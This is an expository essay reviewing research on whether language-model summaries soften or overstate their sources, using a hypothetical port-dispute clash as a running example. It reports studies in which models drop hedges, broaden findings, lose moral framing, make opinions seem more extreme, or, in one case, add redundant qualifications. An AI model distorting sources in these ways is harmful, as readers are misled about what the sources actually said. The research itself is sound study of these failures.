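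Part of the gap may come from comparing the score of one summary with the average score of about 107 reviews. If 85% of a hotel's reviews score 0.95 and the rest score −0.65, the average is 0.71. A summary that spent most of its length on the satisfied guests and one sentence on the others might still score above 0.9. Hotels with excellent reviews also can't show a large gap, because the scale stops at 1. And TripAdvisor may have instructed its model to use an upbeat tone, in which case the softening would be company policy rather than the model's default behavior.

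Even so, summaries of disputes could go wrong in the same way. If 85 of 100 witnesses at the port saw only some pushing and 15 saw guards beating people on the ground, a summary that reflected the typical statement would leave out the 15 most important statements.

### The KL penalty as a suspect

One possible cause of softening is RLHF, the stage of training that steers a model towards outputs people rate highly. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues argued this in *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (June 2026) and again, with different figures, in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (August 2026). They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, then compared the models' summaries after supervised fine-tuning alone with their summaries after RLHF.

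In RLHF, training adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π_θ(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ) ]

Here *x* is the source, *y* is a summary the model writes, and E means the average over many of them. *R* is the score from the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate the summary. π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model in training gives that summary, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability the fine-tuned model gave it before RLHF began. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different, so subtracting it penalises the model in training for differing from the fine-tuned model. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

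Krasitskii and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse summaries, without a separate reward model. DPO has its own β, which also controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The main measure was sentiment variance, or how widely the summaries' sentiment scores differ. A low variance means that the summaries have a similar tone. The August paper gives these results:

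| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Fall from fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 0.210 | – |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| RLHF | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% |
| RLHF | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% |

The abstract reports a fall of 30–40% for RLHF, but none of the three RLHF results in the table is in that range. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also noticed the softening. On a scale where lower scores meant more neutral summaries, they gave the RLHF model an average of 2.1 and the fine-tuned model 3.4.

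The June paper also compares summaries with their sources in eight languages. Variance fell by 25% in English, from 0.72 to 0.54, and by 38% in Hungarian, from 0.64 to 0.40. These figures are weaker evidence against RLHF because they include any softening from shortening the text. Krasitskii and colleagues also kept only sources that a classifier confidently labelled positive or negative, so noise in the scores alone could make the summaries look milder. Machine translation may explain some of the differences between languages.

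### Why the explanation doesn't fit

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty, arguing that it discourages rare words and that emotional words are often rare. But the penalty compares a word's probability with its probability in the fine-tuned model, not with how common the word is in general. If the fine-tuned model often wrote "brutal" about events like the one at the port, the penalty would discourage using the word much less often.

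This conflicts with the table. On the usual account of RLHF, a larger penalty (β) holds the model closer to its starting point, where the variance was 0.210, so raising β should preserve more of the variance. Krasitskii and colleagues report that the variance instead fell from 0.184 to 0.073 as β rose from 0.05 to 0.20.

A small example shows what the formula predicts. The policy that maximises *J* gives each summary a probability proportional to

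π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp( *R*(*x*, *y*) / β )

Suppose the fine-tuned model is equally likely to write "brutal attack" or "incident", and the reward model scores "incident" 0.2 points higher. After ideal training, the model would write "brutal attack" 2% of the time if the penalty β is 0.05, 12% if it is 0.10 and 27% if it is 0.20. If the reward model scored both phrases equally, the model would still use each half the time, whatever the penalty.

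A weak penalty might let training go wrong and produce erratic text, which could explain a fairly high variance at a β of 0.05. It would not explain why the variance at 0.20 is only about a third of its starting value. A coding error or some other difference between the training runs could produce the pattern.

The August paper supports its explanation with an analysis of which parts of the training objective made emotional words less likely. It attributes about 82% of the "negative attribution" on these words to the KL penalty. But the table behind that figure also gives 58% for the reward model and 75% for a third component that limits the size of each training step. These add up to far more than 100% because each is the negative share of that component's own effect, so the 82% isn't the penalty's share of the total suppression. The June paper reports shares of the total, with 62% for the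 penalty and 28% for the reward model. Even the 62% can't show that the penalty started the softening, because the penalty only keeps the model close to its starting point and has no effect until something else moves the model away from it.

Krasitskii and colleagues also tested a remedy, which weakens the penalty for words that carry sentiment. It multiplies the penalty on each word by

*w* = 1 − γ × *s*

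where *s* is 1 for a sentiment word and 0 for any other. With γ at 0.3, sentiment words get 70% of the normal penalty. Variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158, and to 0.167 with γ at 0.5, while overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed. The papers describe this as an 18–22% reduction in drift, although the variance figures imply that the change recovered about 42% and 52% of the loss.

This result fits their explanation but raises the same difficulty. A weaker penalty should give the reward model more influence over emotional words, which would make the softening worse if the reward model scored mild ones higher.

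### A preference for mild wording

The main rival explanation is that people, or the reward models that learn from them, prefer mild summaries. Suppose half the raters sympathise with the union and half with the company. "Brutal attack" might get 9 out of 10 from the first group and 3 from the second, an average of 6, while "clash" gets 7 from both. Training would then favour "clash", even though the union's supporters think it understates what happened. Raters with no stake in the dispute might also find a calm summary more professional, particularly if they don't check it against the source.

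The August paper partly accepts this. It suggests that neutral wording is the safest choice for a reward model that has to combine conflicting preferences, and that the reward model may cause some of the softening that remained after the remedy. The DPO results are compatible with this explanation, because DPO also learns from human preferences.

A preference for mild wording would explain why variance fell after RLHF, but not why it fell further as the KL penalty rose. The usual account doesn't explain the further drop, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment. For now, the evidence that RLHF softened these two models' summaries is stronger than the evidence that the KL penalty was the reason.

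Researchers could test this directly with little effort. They could take articles that describe a "brutal attack" and give a reward model pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they keep "brutal". If the model consistently scored the milder summary higher, the preference for milder language would be present before the KL penalty had any effect. Human raters could judge the same pairs, with and without the article, to show whether the reward model had learned the preference from people.

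### Journalists' morally charged words

News articles are closer to the port dispute than product reviews are, and their moral language overlaps with the thick terms used in disputes. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, tested whether summaries keep this moral language. They used 400 articles in which annotators had marked each word for an event as neutral or morally charged. About 21% of these words were charged, or roughly 24 per article. One article quoted campaigners' fierce criticism of an American climate plan. A summary saying only that they "criticized" the plan would be true but would hide how strongly they felt.

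Liscio and colleagues had three models write summaries of up to 200 words for 60 of the articles, using five methods:

- A plain request for a summary.
- A request that also told the model to preserve the article's moral framing.
- A request to list the charged words first and then keep them.
- A request that supplied the words the annotators had marked.
- A request that supplied words picked out by a separate classifier, which Liscio and colleagues had trained on the annotations.

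Llama-3-70B's plain summaries kept an average of 5.9 charged words. The average rose to 6.5 with the instruction about framing, 7.3 with the model's own list, 8.8 with the classifier's list and 10.0 with the annotators' list. These counts show that the instructions led the model to keep more charged words. They don't show that plain summaries soften the language, because any short summary omits most of an article's words, charged or not.

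The figures on quotations are better evidence of softening. The articles averaged 4.27 quotations, of which 2.33 (55%) contained a charged word. The plain summaries averaged 1.15, of which 0.38 (33%) did. Some of the drop in the charged share may be an effect of length, since a shorter quotation is less likely to contain a charged word. Either way, a reader of the port summary would lose something if it left out "brutal attack" and kept a duller quotation.

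Liscio and colleagues also had crowd workers highlight the passages of an article that they considered morally framed, then rate from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. The plain summaries averaged 3.15 and those made with the classifier's list averaged 3.40, a small but statistically reliable difference. The difference was much larger among eight experts in media and communication, who rated the summaries of 24 articles and gave the plain ones 2.83 on average and the others 3.96. Loss of moral framing accounted for 58% of the experts' comments on the plain summaries and 2% of their comments on those made with the list.

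The number of charged words a summary kept did not reliably predict the crowd workers' ratings. A summary can keep the word "attack" but change who attacked whom, or drop "brutal" but describe the beating in detail. Counting the severity words that a summary keeps may therefore be a poor way to measure its fidelity.

When models were asked to preserve moral language, a larger share of the experts' comments said that a summary had added such language to a neutral passage. The share was 3% for the plain summaries, 14% when the model had only the instruction about framing, and 23% when it had made its own list of charged words. The models were also bad at making these lists, which scored 22 to 24 on a 100-point measure of how well they matched the annotators' choices, compared with 47 for the classifier. A model that fails to identify the reporter's charged words may add its own instead.

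### When softening is a mistake

Softening is a mistake when the user wants to know what a source alleged or found, but dropping an adjective is not always an error. If a union's leaflet calls an attack "brutal", "savage" and "vicious", a summary that keeps one of those words has probably kept the point.

Other people want milder wording. Intense language heightened readers' negative emotions in the experiment by Khatiwada and colleagues, and someone who reads about violence for work might reasonably ask for a calmer version. A model that replaces "a horrific beating" with "a beating" is following that request. But a request for calmer wording doesn't permit the model to drop facts or change what other people said, so the summary should keep the fractures, the batons and the finding against three guards. "The union called it an incident" would still be false, but the model could write that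 the union strongly condemned the guards.

Other people may also read a calm summary besides the person who asked for it. If a port manager requests one and forwards it to the board, the directors will take "scuffle" as a description of what happened unless the summary says the wording is deliberately mild. Liscio and colleagues suggest showing readers a version that keeps the moral framing alongside a neutral one. That would double the length of a one-sentence summary, so it would usually be simpler to keep the wording as strong as the source's by default and offer a milder version on request. Readers can ask for calmer language if a summary upsets them, but they are unlikely to ask for stronger language if they don't know the model removed it.

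## Evidence that summaries overstate

A summary that changes a doctor's "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" overstates how certain the doctor was, though not how severe the illness is. Researchers have found this kind of overstatement in summaries of medical notes and scientific papers, and a related change in summaries of opinion writing. Hardly anyone has looked for it in summaries of disputes.

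### Lost hedges in medical notes

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether models keep the doubt that clinicians express. They took 1,200 hospital documents, such as radiology findings and discharge diagnoses, and used a program to find 9,184 pairs of a cue and its target. In "possible pneumonia", "possible" is the cue and "pneumonia" the target. Each cue had one of five levels:

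- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probably present ("likely")
- possibly present ("may be")
- undetermined ("unclear")
- only something to check for ("rule out")

Three models then summarised each document for the next clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. They did both tasks twice, once with a simple request and once with extra instructions to use only information in the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The table gives percentages and covers only the targets the models mentioned.

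| Model and task | Same level, simple request | Same level, extra instructions | Made definite, simple request | Made definite, extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43 | 63 | 42 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 46 | 63 | 38 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44 | 56 | 38 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain language | 34 | 43 | 45 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain language | 39 | 46 | 43 | 37 |
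| gpt-oss-120b, plain language | 38 | 48 | 43 | 34 |

With the simple request, fewer than half the cues kept their level of certainty. About two in five targets became definite statements, while only 1% to 2% became more doubtful. The extra instructions raised the share of cues that kept their level by 7 to 19 percentage points, but the best result was still only 63%. Those instructions also called for the original level of detail and a neutral tone, so the sentence about hedges may not account for the whole increase.

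The summaries left out roughly half the targets. With the simple request, only about 24% of the original pairs appeared in the summary with their level unchanged (for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.55 × 0.43 ≈ 0.24). With the extra instructions, 33% to 42% did. It is often reasonable for a short summary to leave out a possible diagnosis, but not to state it as definite.

The figure of two in five may be too high as a measure of lost doubt. More than a third of the pairs were denials like "no pneumonia", which express no doubt, and the results don't separate them from the rest. If the scoring recognised only the listed cues, a correct paraphrase such as "you do not have pneumonia" would count as a lost cue, because "do not have" isn't on the list. The program that built the benchmark also made mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct.

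Failing to understand the cues explains only part of the problem. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single snippets, it picked the correct level out of five 78% of the time. Common quality checks would also miss the change, since every set of outputs scored between 82% and 86% on a widely used measure of similarity in meaning, whether or not the models had kept the doubt.

### From "alleged assault" to "assault"

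A model can turn "alleged assault" into "assault" by dropping one word, just as it turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", and the sentence still reads well. At the rates in the table, summaries written in response to a simple request would present as fact about 40 of every 100 allegations they mentioned.

Findings from medical summaries may not carry over to disputes, where the true rate of overstatement could be quite different. "Possible" expresses the writer's own doubt, while "alleged" attributes the claim to someone else. Newspapers also use "alleged" routinely, partly for legal reasons, so models trained on news may be much better at keeping it. They may be worse at keeping less standard hedges, such as "appears to show" in "footage that appears to show a guard striking a picket".

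News organisations have found related mistakes in chatbots' answers about the news. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* reports that chatbots "struggled to differentiate between opinion and fact" and editorialised. Presenting the union's opinion of the guards as fact would be a mistake of this kind. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports a 45% rate of misrepresentation in a larger project covering 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. That figure includes all kinds of misrepresentation, so it can't show whether overstatement is more common than softening.

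### Does certainty usually rise?

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured both increases and decreases in certainty. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, and also rewrote them as if for The New York Times. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether each rewrite or its source expressed more certainty, without being told which was which.

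Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of the sentences when paraphrasing, and a Gemini 3.1 model changed 60%. Both changed 75% when writing as a journalist. Most of the five models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Both Claude and Gemini tended to replace hedged findings with phrases like "scientists have discovered", so a news story about the port dispute could overstate more than a paraphrase would.

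These percentages include slight changes, which people often disagree about. When 129 people compared some of the same pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha. But GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% had become more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. News of a dispute often goes through several versions too, for example when a chatbot summarises an article based on an agency report of a union's statement.

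Most of these models are small or no longer current, but the leading models of late 2026 also overstate what their sources establish. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied a given research question. For questions from newly accepted papers, the models' answers included 43 claims that an earlier paper had nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34. Like the test of Gemini on single snippets, this suggests that a model can often detect an overstatement it has just written.

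Some recent models instead add too much doubt, depending on the request. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models paragraphs from computer science papers. None of the models added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6-Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. In paragraphs analysing results, it added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none.

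Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-Astra's rewrites against the full papers. They found that most of its retractions corrected overstated claims, but most of the qualifications it added were redundant. Similarly, someone who asks for a summary of the port dispute that "nobody could challenge" might get "guards may have used excessive force", even though the inspectorate found that three of them did.

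### Findings that become too broad

A summary can also overstate how many people or cases a finding covers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

- **Generics**, which drop the number or group studied, as in "parental warmth is protective".
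- **Present tense**, which turns what happened in one study into a general truth.
- **Recommendations**, where the source only described a result.

The equivalent in the port dispute would be changing "three guards used excessive force" to "port guards use excessive force". The severity word is the same, but the claim now covers every guard and describes a habit.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions. When the models were given a simple request, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained at least one, as did 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's and 46 of DeepSeek's. The Claude models did not differ reliably from the abstracts, although 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained at least one.

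Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain broad conclusions, but this figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. For example, the odds ratio for Llama's summaries compared with the abstracts was 39, but the share containing a broad conclusion rose from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times. The experts' summaries did not differ reliably from the articles in this respect, which shows that a summary can be short without being too broad.

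Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The extra instructions in the medical study worked better, perhaps because they specified the mistake to avoid. A request to "be accurate" doesn't specify that a detail like "three guards" should be kept even if the sentence becomes less fluent.

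The result carries over to disputes only in part, because much of it may reflect changes in tense. Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown for eight combinations of model and prompt, covering four older models with up to three prompts each. In all eight, the number of summaries counted as overgeneralising equals the number that changed from past to present tense. This would be expected if nearly every broad conclusion is in the present tense. Scientists often write "the drug reduced pain" where summarisers write "the drug reduces pain", but a summary of a clash at a port normally stays in the past tense. The measure would also miss a past-tense overstatement such as "guards used excessive force" when the finding covers only three guards.

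### Hedges in speech

Hearings and witness interviews contain many more casual hedges than articles do. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared the hedges in transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health with those in a model's summaries of the transcripts. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel that", fell from about 5% of the words in the transcripts to 0.9% in the summaries. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became more common, but by much less than the conversational ones fell.

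Words that express certainty also became less common, as did words for positive and negative emotions, while institutional and technical terms became more common. Wake and colleagues conclude that the summaries read more like polished explanations, rather than simply sounding more certain.

The change affected how another model judged the videos. Of 64 videos with false or misleading health claims, it wrongly accepted one when it had the full transcript and 32 when it had only the summary. Summaries also omit content, so the lost hedges may explain little of the difference. The summarising model was also a small version of Qwen2, which is now old.

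Even so, the pattern is a concern for anyone summarising testimony. Suppose a witness at the port says, "I think he, kind of, hit him, maybe with the baton." Some of those hedges are only habits of speech, but "maybe" could express real doubt about the baton. A summary that reads "The witness stated that the guard struck the picket with a baton" is no more emotional than the testimony, but it would be far more damaging to the guard.

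### Framing in one-sentence news summaries

News summaries provide closer evidence, although it covers a broader kind of change. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) analysed 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, most of which are now old. Three GPT models were used to classify each summary, by vote, as "framed" or not, meaning whether it steered readers towards an interpretation through its wording, emphasis or omissions. In one example, the human summary listed the unexpected meats a study had found in South African burgers and sausages, while the model's summary used the phrase "growing scandal".

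To correct for errors by the GPT models, the researchers had experts label 320 summaries. The experts considered 77.8% of the summaries that the models called framed to be framed, and 16.3% of the others. If the models call a share *p* of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate is therefore

rate = 0.778*p* + 0.163(1 − *p*)

Many of the larger systems had higher corrected rates than the people who wrote the BBC's summaries. The human rate was about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded it for political news. Systems trained on the BBC's summaries had rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower, so the other systems' higher rates may partly reflect that they had not learned the BBC's house style.

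A higher rate of framing doesn't mean that the summaries overstated anything. "Brutal attack" and "regrettable scuffle" would both count as framing if a summary used them in its own voice, even though the second softens the account. The comparison was also with human summaries rather than the original articles, so a model that kept a reporter's slant could score as badly as one that added its own.

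### Calmer paragraphs with stronger opinions

The clearest evidence that a model can soften and strengthen a text at once comes from opinion writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults responded to each of three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory, by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons as bullet points and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

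A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had helped with any of them. The main analysis left out AI paragraphs that writers liked less than their own. The table shows how AI assistance changed readers' average impressions, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Impression of the writer or text | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 |
| More optimistic | +9.6 |
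| More confident | +7.8 |
| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 |
| Fearful | −0.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

All three models tended to make the writing seem less angry but more extreme and more confident. Whether they would appear to have softened or strengthened it therefore depends on which of these is measured.

The confidence ratings also became more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points, while those who already seemed confident (at the 90th) gained 2.6. If something similar happens in summaries, a hesitant statement from the port company could gain more apparent confidence than a forceful leaflet from the union.

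Writers mostly accepted these changes. They edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, although most said they didn't want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers about the distortions had no reliable effect on either rate. Asking a union official to approve an AI summary of the union's position may therefore be a weak safeguard.

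The changes had some effect on readers' behaviour and opinions. In a game with small sums of real money, 802 readers entrusted AI-assisted writers with an average of 1.56 pence more out of 20. A further 7,996 readers moved 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale towards the paragraph's position after reading AI-assisted text. This advantage was 2.87 points where AI had changed impressions of the writer a lot, but there was no reliable effect where it had changed them little.

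### Two attempts to keep the writer's position

Röttger and colleagues then tried to stop the models from making opinions seem more extreme, in an experiment with 769 new writers. They first tried a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model to preserve the writer's position. Extremity increased by 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The instruction may have helped slightly, but most of the increase remained.

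The second attempt, reranking, had the model write several candidate paragraphs and used reward models to choose between them. One reward model predicted what position readers would see in each candidate, from 0 to 100. Another used the writer's bullet points to predict what position readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. For each candidate *k*, the difference in extremity is

δ_*k* = |candidate's position − 50| − |writer's position − 50|

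The system chose the candidate with the smallest value of *w* × |δ_*k*|, where *w* is 0.688 if the candidate is more extreme than the writer and 0.448 otherwise. These weights match the shares of writers in the main study who objected to seeming more extreme (68.8%) and to seeming more moderate (44.8%).

Reranking cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because reranking also reduced changes that they liked. The gain in confidence shrank by 27%, for example, and so did the gain in clarity. Readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find that writer confident and clear, so it was hard to reduce one impression without the others.

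The weights also favour moderation. Suppose the writer's position is 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A candidate at 76 scores 0.688 × 6 ≈ 4.1 and a candidate at 62 scores 0.448 × 8 ≈ 3.6, so the system picks the lower-scoring second candidate, although it is further from the writer's position. That is defensible when most writers would rather seem too moderate than too extreme. In a summary of the port dispute, a similar rule would favour understating the guards' conduct over overstating it, and the injured pickets might object to that.

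All of this evidence comes from opinion writing, where the model speaks for one person and often has to expand a few bullet points, whereas a summariser shortens a text and may have to represent several parties. The task most like summarising was rewriting a full paragraph, which changed readers' impressions by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 10.2 when the model had only bullet points.

### Why both findings can be true

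Most of the studies that found softening measured sentiment or morally charged words, while most of those that found overstatement measured certainty or scope. A summary can soften and overstate the same sentence. If an article says that guards "may have brutally attacked" pickets and the summary says that guards "attacked" them, the summary has dropped a severity word and a hedge, so it describes milder conduct with more certainty.

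Which change matters more depends on the reader. As a rough model, suppose that a reader's overall impression of the guards is

impression = probability that the claim is true × severity if true

Suggested likelihood and severity both affect how bad the conduct seems. If the hedged sentence suggests a 50% chance of conduct that rates 80 out of 100, multiplying the two gives 40. If the summary's plain sentence suggests a 90% chance of conduct that rates 60, the result is 54, so the summary makes the guards look worse even though its wording is milder. Readers probably don't multiply so neatly, but a sentiment classifier would miss most of the change in certainty.

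The same training could encourage both softening and overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate outputs during RLHF may prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If raters also prefer mild wording, as the research on softening suggests, a model would learn to use mild but confident wording. No experiment has yet tested the two preferences together.

This explanation doesn't fit every finding. Summaries of product reviews often turned praise into neutral language, while AI-assisted opinion paragraphs seemed more optimistic than the originals. GPT-6-Astra added doubt when asked to make a paragraph hold up under review. Whether models inflate or soften depends on what researchers measure, which model they use and what they ask it to do.

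### Testing summaries of disputes directly

A direct test would have to measure severity, certainty, attribution and scope separately. Researchers could write articles about clashes like the one at the port and vary four details independently:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "rough" | "brutal" |
| Certainty | "were" | "may have been" |
| Attribution | the inspectorate | the union |
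| Scope | "three guards" | "the guards" |

That gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of each article. A model could summarise each version, and readers could then answer a separate question about each feature: how bad the conduct was if the claim is true, how certain the text makes it sound that the conduct happened, who is making the judgement, and how many guards the claim covers. They could also say how angry the text sounds, since a summary can sound calmer without making the conduct seem less serious.

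The researchers would also have to count omissions separately. If a summary doesn't mention the guards' conduct, there is no wording to compare with the source, and scoring it as zero would make the model seem to soften far more than it does. People should summarise the same articles at the same length, to show how much of any change comes from shortening alone. A different group of readers could then read only the summary or only the article and say how badly the guards behaved overall. Their answers would show whether dropping "may have been" affects readers' judgement more than dropping "brutal".

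## Whether both sides of a dispute get the same words

A model that neither strengthens nor softens descriptions on average can still favour one side every time. Bertrand Russell illustrated this kind of bias on BBC radio in 1948: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool." All three people refuse to change their minds, and only the speaker's attitude to them differs.

Suppose an article about the port dispute calls both the company's negotiator and the union's negotiator "obstinate", but a summary calls the company's negotiator "firm" and the union's "pig-headed". If readers rate how bad the conduct sounds at 30 out of 100 for "firm", 50 for "obstinate" and 70 for "pig-headed", the drift is −20 for the company and +20 for the union. The mean drift is zero, but the party gap, which is the difference between the two sides' drift, is 40 points in the company's favour.

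A single summary rarely shows whether a model is biased, because real articles seldom describe both sides in the same words. If a summary describes the union's negotiator as more stubborn than the company's, that may be accurate. To find out whether the model favours the company, researchers need to know what it would have written if the parties had swapped roles.

### The swap test

A swap test produces that missing summary. For the port dispute, it would go like this:

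1. Copy the reporter's article and exchange guards and pickets throughout, along with the company and the union. In the copy, three pickets used "excessive force", the company calls the event a "brutal attack" and the union calls it a "regrettable scuffle". The injuries and the adjectives stay the same.
2. Have the model summarise each version several times, in separate conversations, because the same request can produce different wording.
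3. Replace the parties' names in the summaries with neutral labels, and ask readers how severe each act sounds.
4. For each act, subtract the average rating when pickets did it from the average rating when guards did it.
5. Repeat this with many articles.

The source's own wording drops out of the calculation. If *s* is the strength of the article's wording for an act, and *w*_G and *w*_P are the strengths of the summaries' wording when guards and pickets did it, then

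(*w*_G − *s*) − (*w*_P − *s*) = *w*_G − *w*_P

If the words used for a baton blow average 55 for severity when a guard delivers the blow and 75 when a picketer does, the model's summaries favour the guards by 20 points, however slanted the original article was.

The test doesn't show which of the two descriptions is skewed. A third version of the article, about "group A" and "group B", can help by providing a baseline. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used a similar baseline for decisions such as loans and promotions. They compared a model's answer about a person of a stated race and gender with its answer when the prompt gave neither.

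Passing the test shows only that both sides get the same words, so researchers still need to check fidelity or accuracy. Some swaps also produce implausible articles, such as one in which pickets carry batons. The test works best when the parties have similar roles, such as two rival unions or two countries.

### Poli-Bias: the same crime by different countries

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran a large swap test on international conflicts. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 short scenarios, mostly about war crimes and crimes against humanity. In one, a country's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to hit a single suspected militant, killing 106 civilians. Russia bombs Ukrainians in one version and Ukraine bombs Russians in the other, with the same date, invented town and casualty figures in both.

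The study covered 32 pairs of countries. Eight pairs had fought recently, such as Russia and Ukraine, and eight had serious political tensions, such as China and Taiwan. The other 16 pairs were controls. Eight had no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight were fictional, such as Estrygon and Barataria.

Seven open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, each responded to 800 pairs of prompts, or 5,600 in total. The prompts asked them to classify the crime, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the attacker or argue the victim's case. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two responses in each pair and scored the inconsistency between them from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

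- framing, or loaded against neutral language
- severity, or how serious the harm sounds
- argument, or how fully the response argues for each side
- normative reasoning, or which legal standards it applies
- attribution, or whom it holds responsible

The total score runs from 0, for equal treatment, to 15. Severity words could affect the first two dimensions, framing and severity. For example, "collateral damage" against "civilian casualties" is a framing difference, and "incident" against "massacre" is a severity difference. The severity dimension also covers hedges, so it mixes how bad an act sounds with how certain it sounds.

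| Model | Conflict and tension pairs | Control pairs | Difference | Rejected the premise for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
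| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

The last column covers the conflict and tension pairs. Every model was less consistent about these pairs than about the controls, by more than chance would explain. On average, the score rose most for framing (0.31 points), followed by attribution (0.25) and severity (0.24). Argument had the highest scores overall, but they were nearly as high for the controls (1.00) as for the conflict and tension pairs (1.18).

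A rise of 0.31 is small on a scale where 1 means a minor difference that leaves the conclusions unchanged. It could mean that about one pair in three gained a slightly more loaded description, or that one in ten gained a glaring contrast.

The models' own severity ratings are a check that doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. On average, the ratings for the two versions of a scenario differed by 0.37 points out of 10 for the conflict and tension pairs and by 0.22 for the controls. The median rating was 10, so the scale left little room for larger differences.

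### How much of the score is favouritism?

Two long responses nearly always differ somewhat, even if the model has no preference. Responses about fictional countries such as Estrygon show how much, because no model was trained on text about them. The fictional countries aren't perfectly neutral, though. In the 37 pairs where either Aurelia or Ferrum was treated more favorably, Aurelia was favored 28 times, perhaps because its name sounds nicer.

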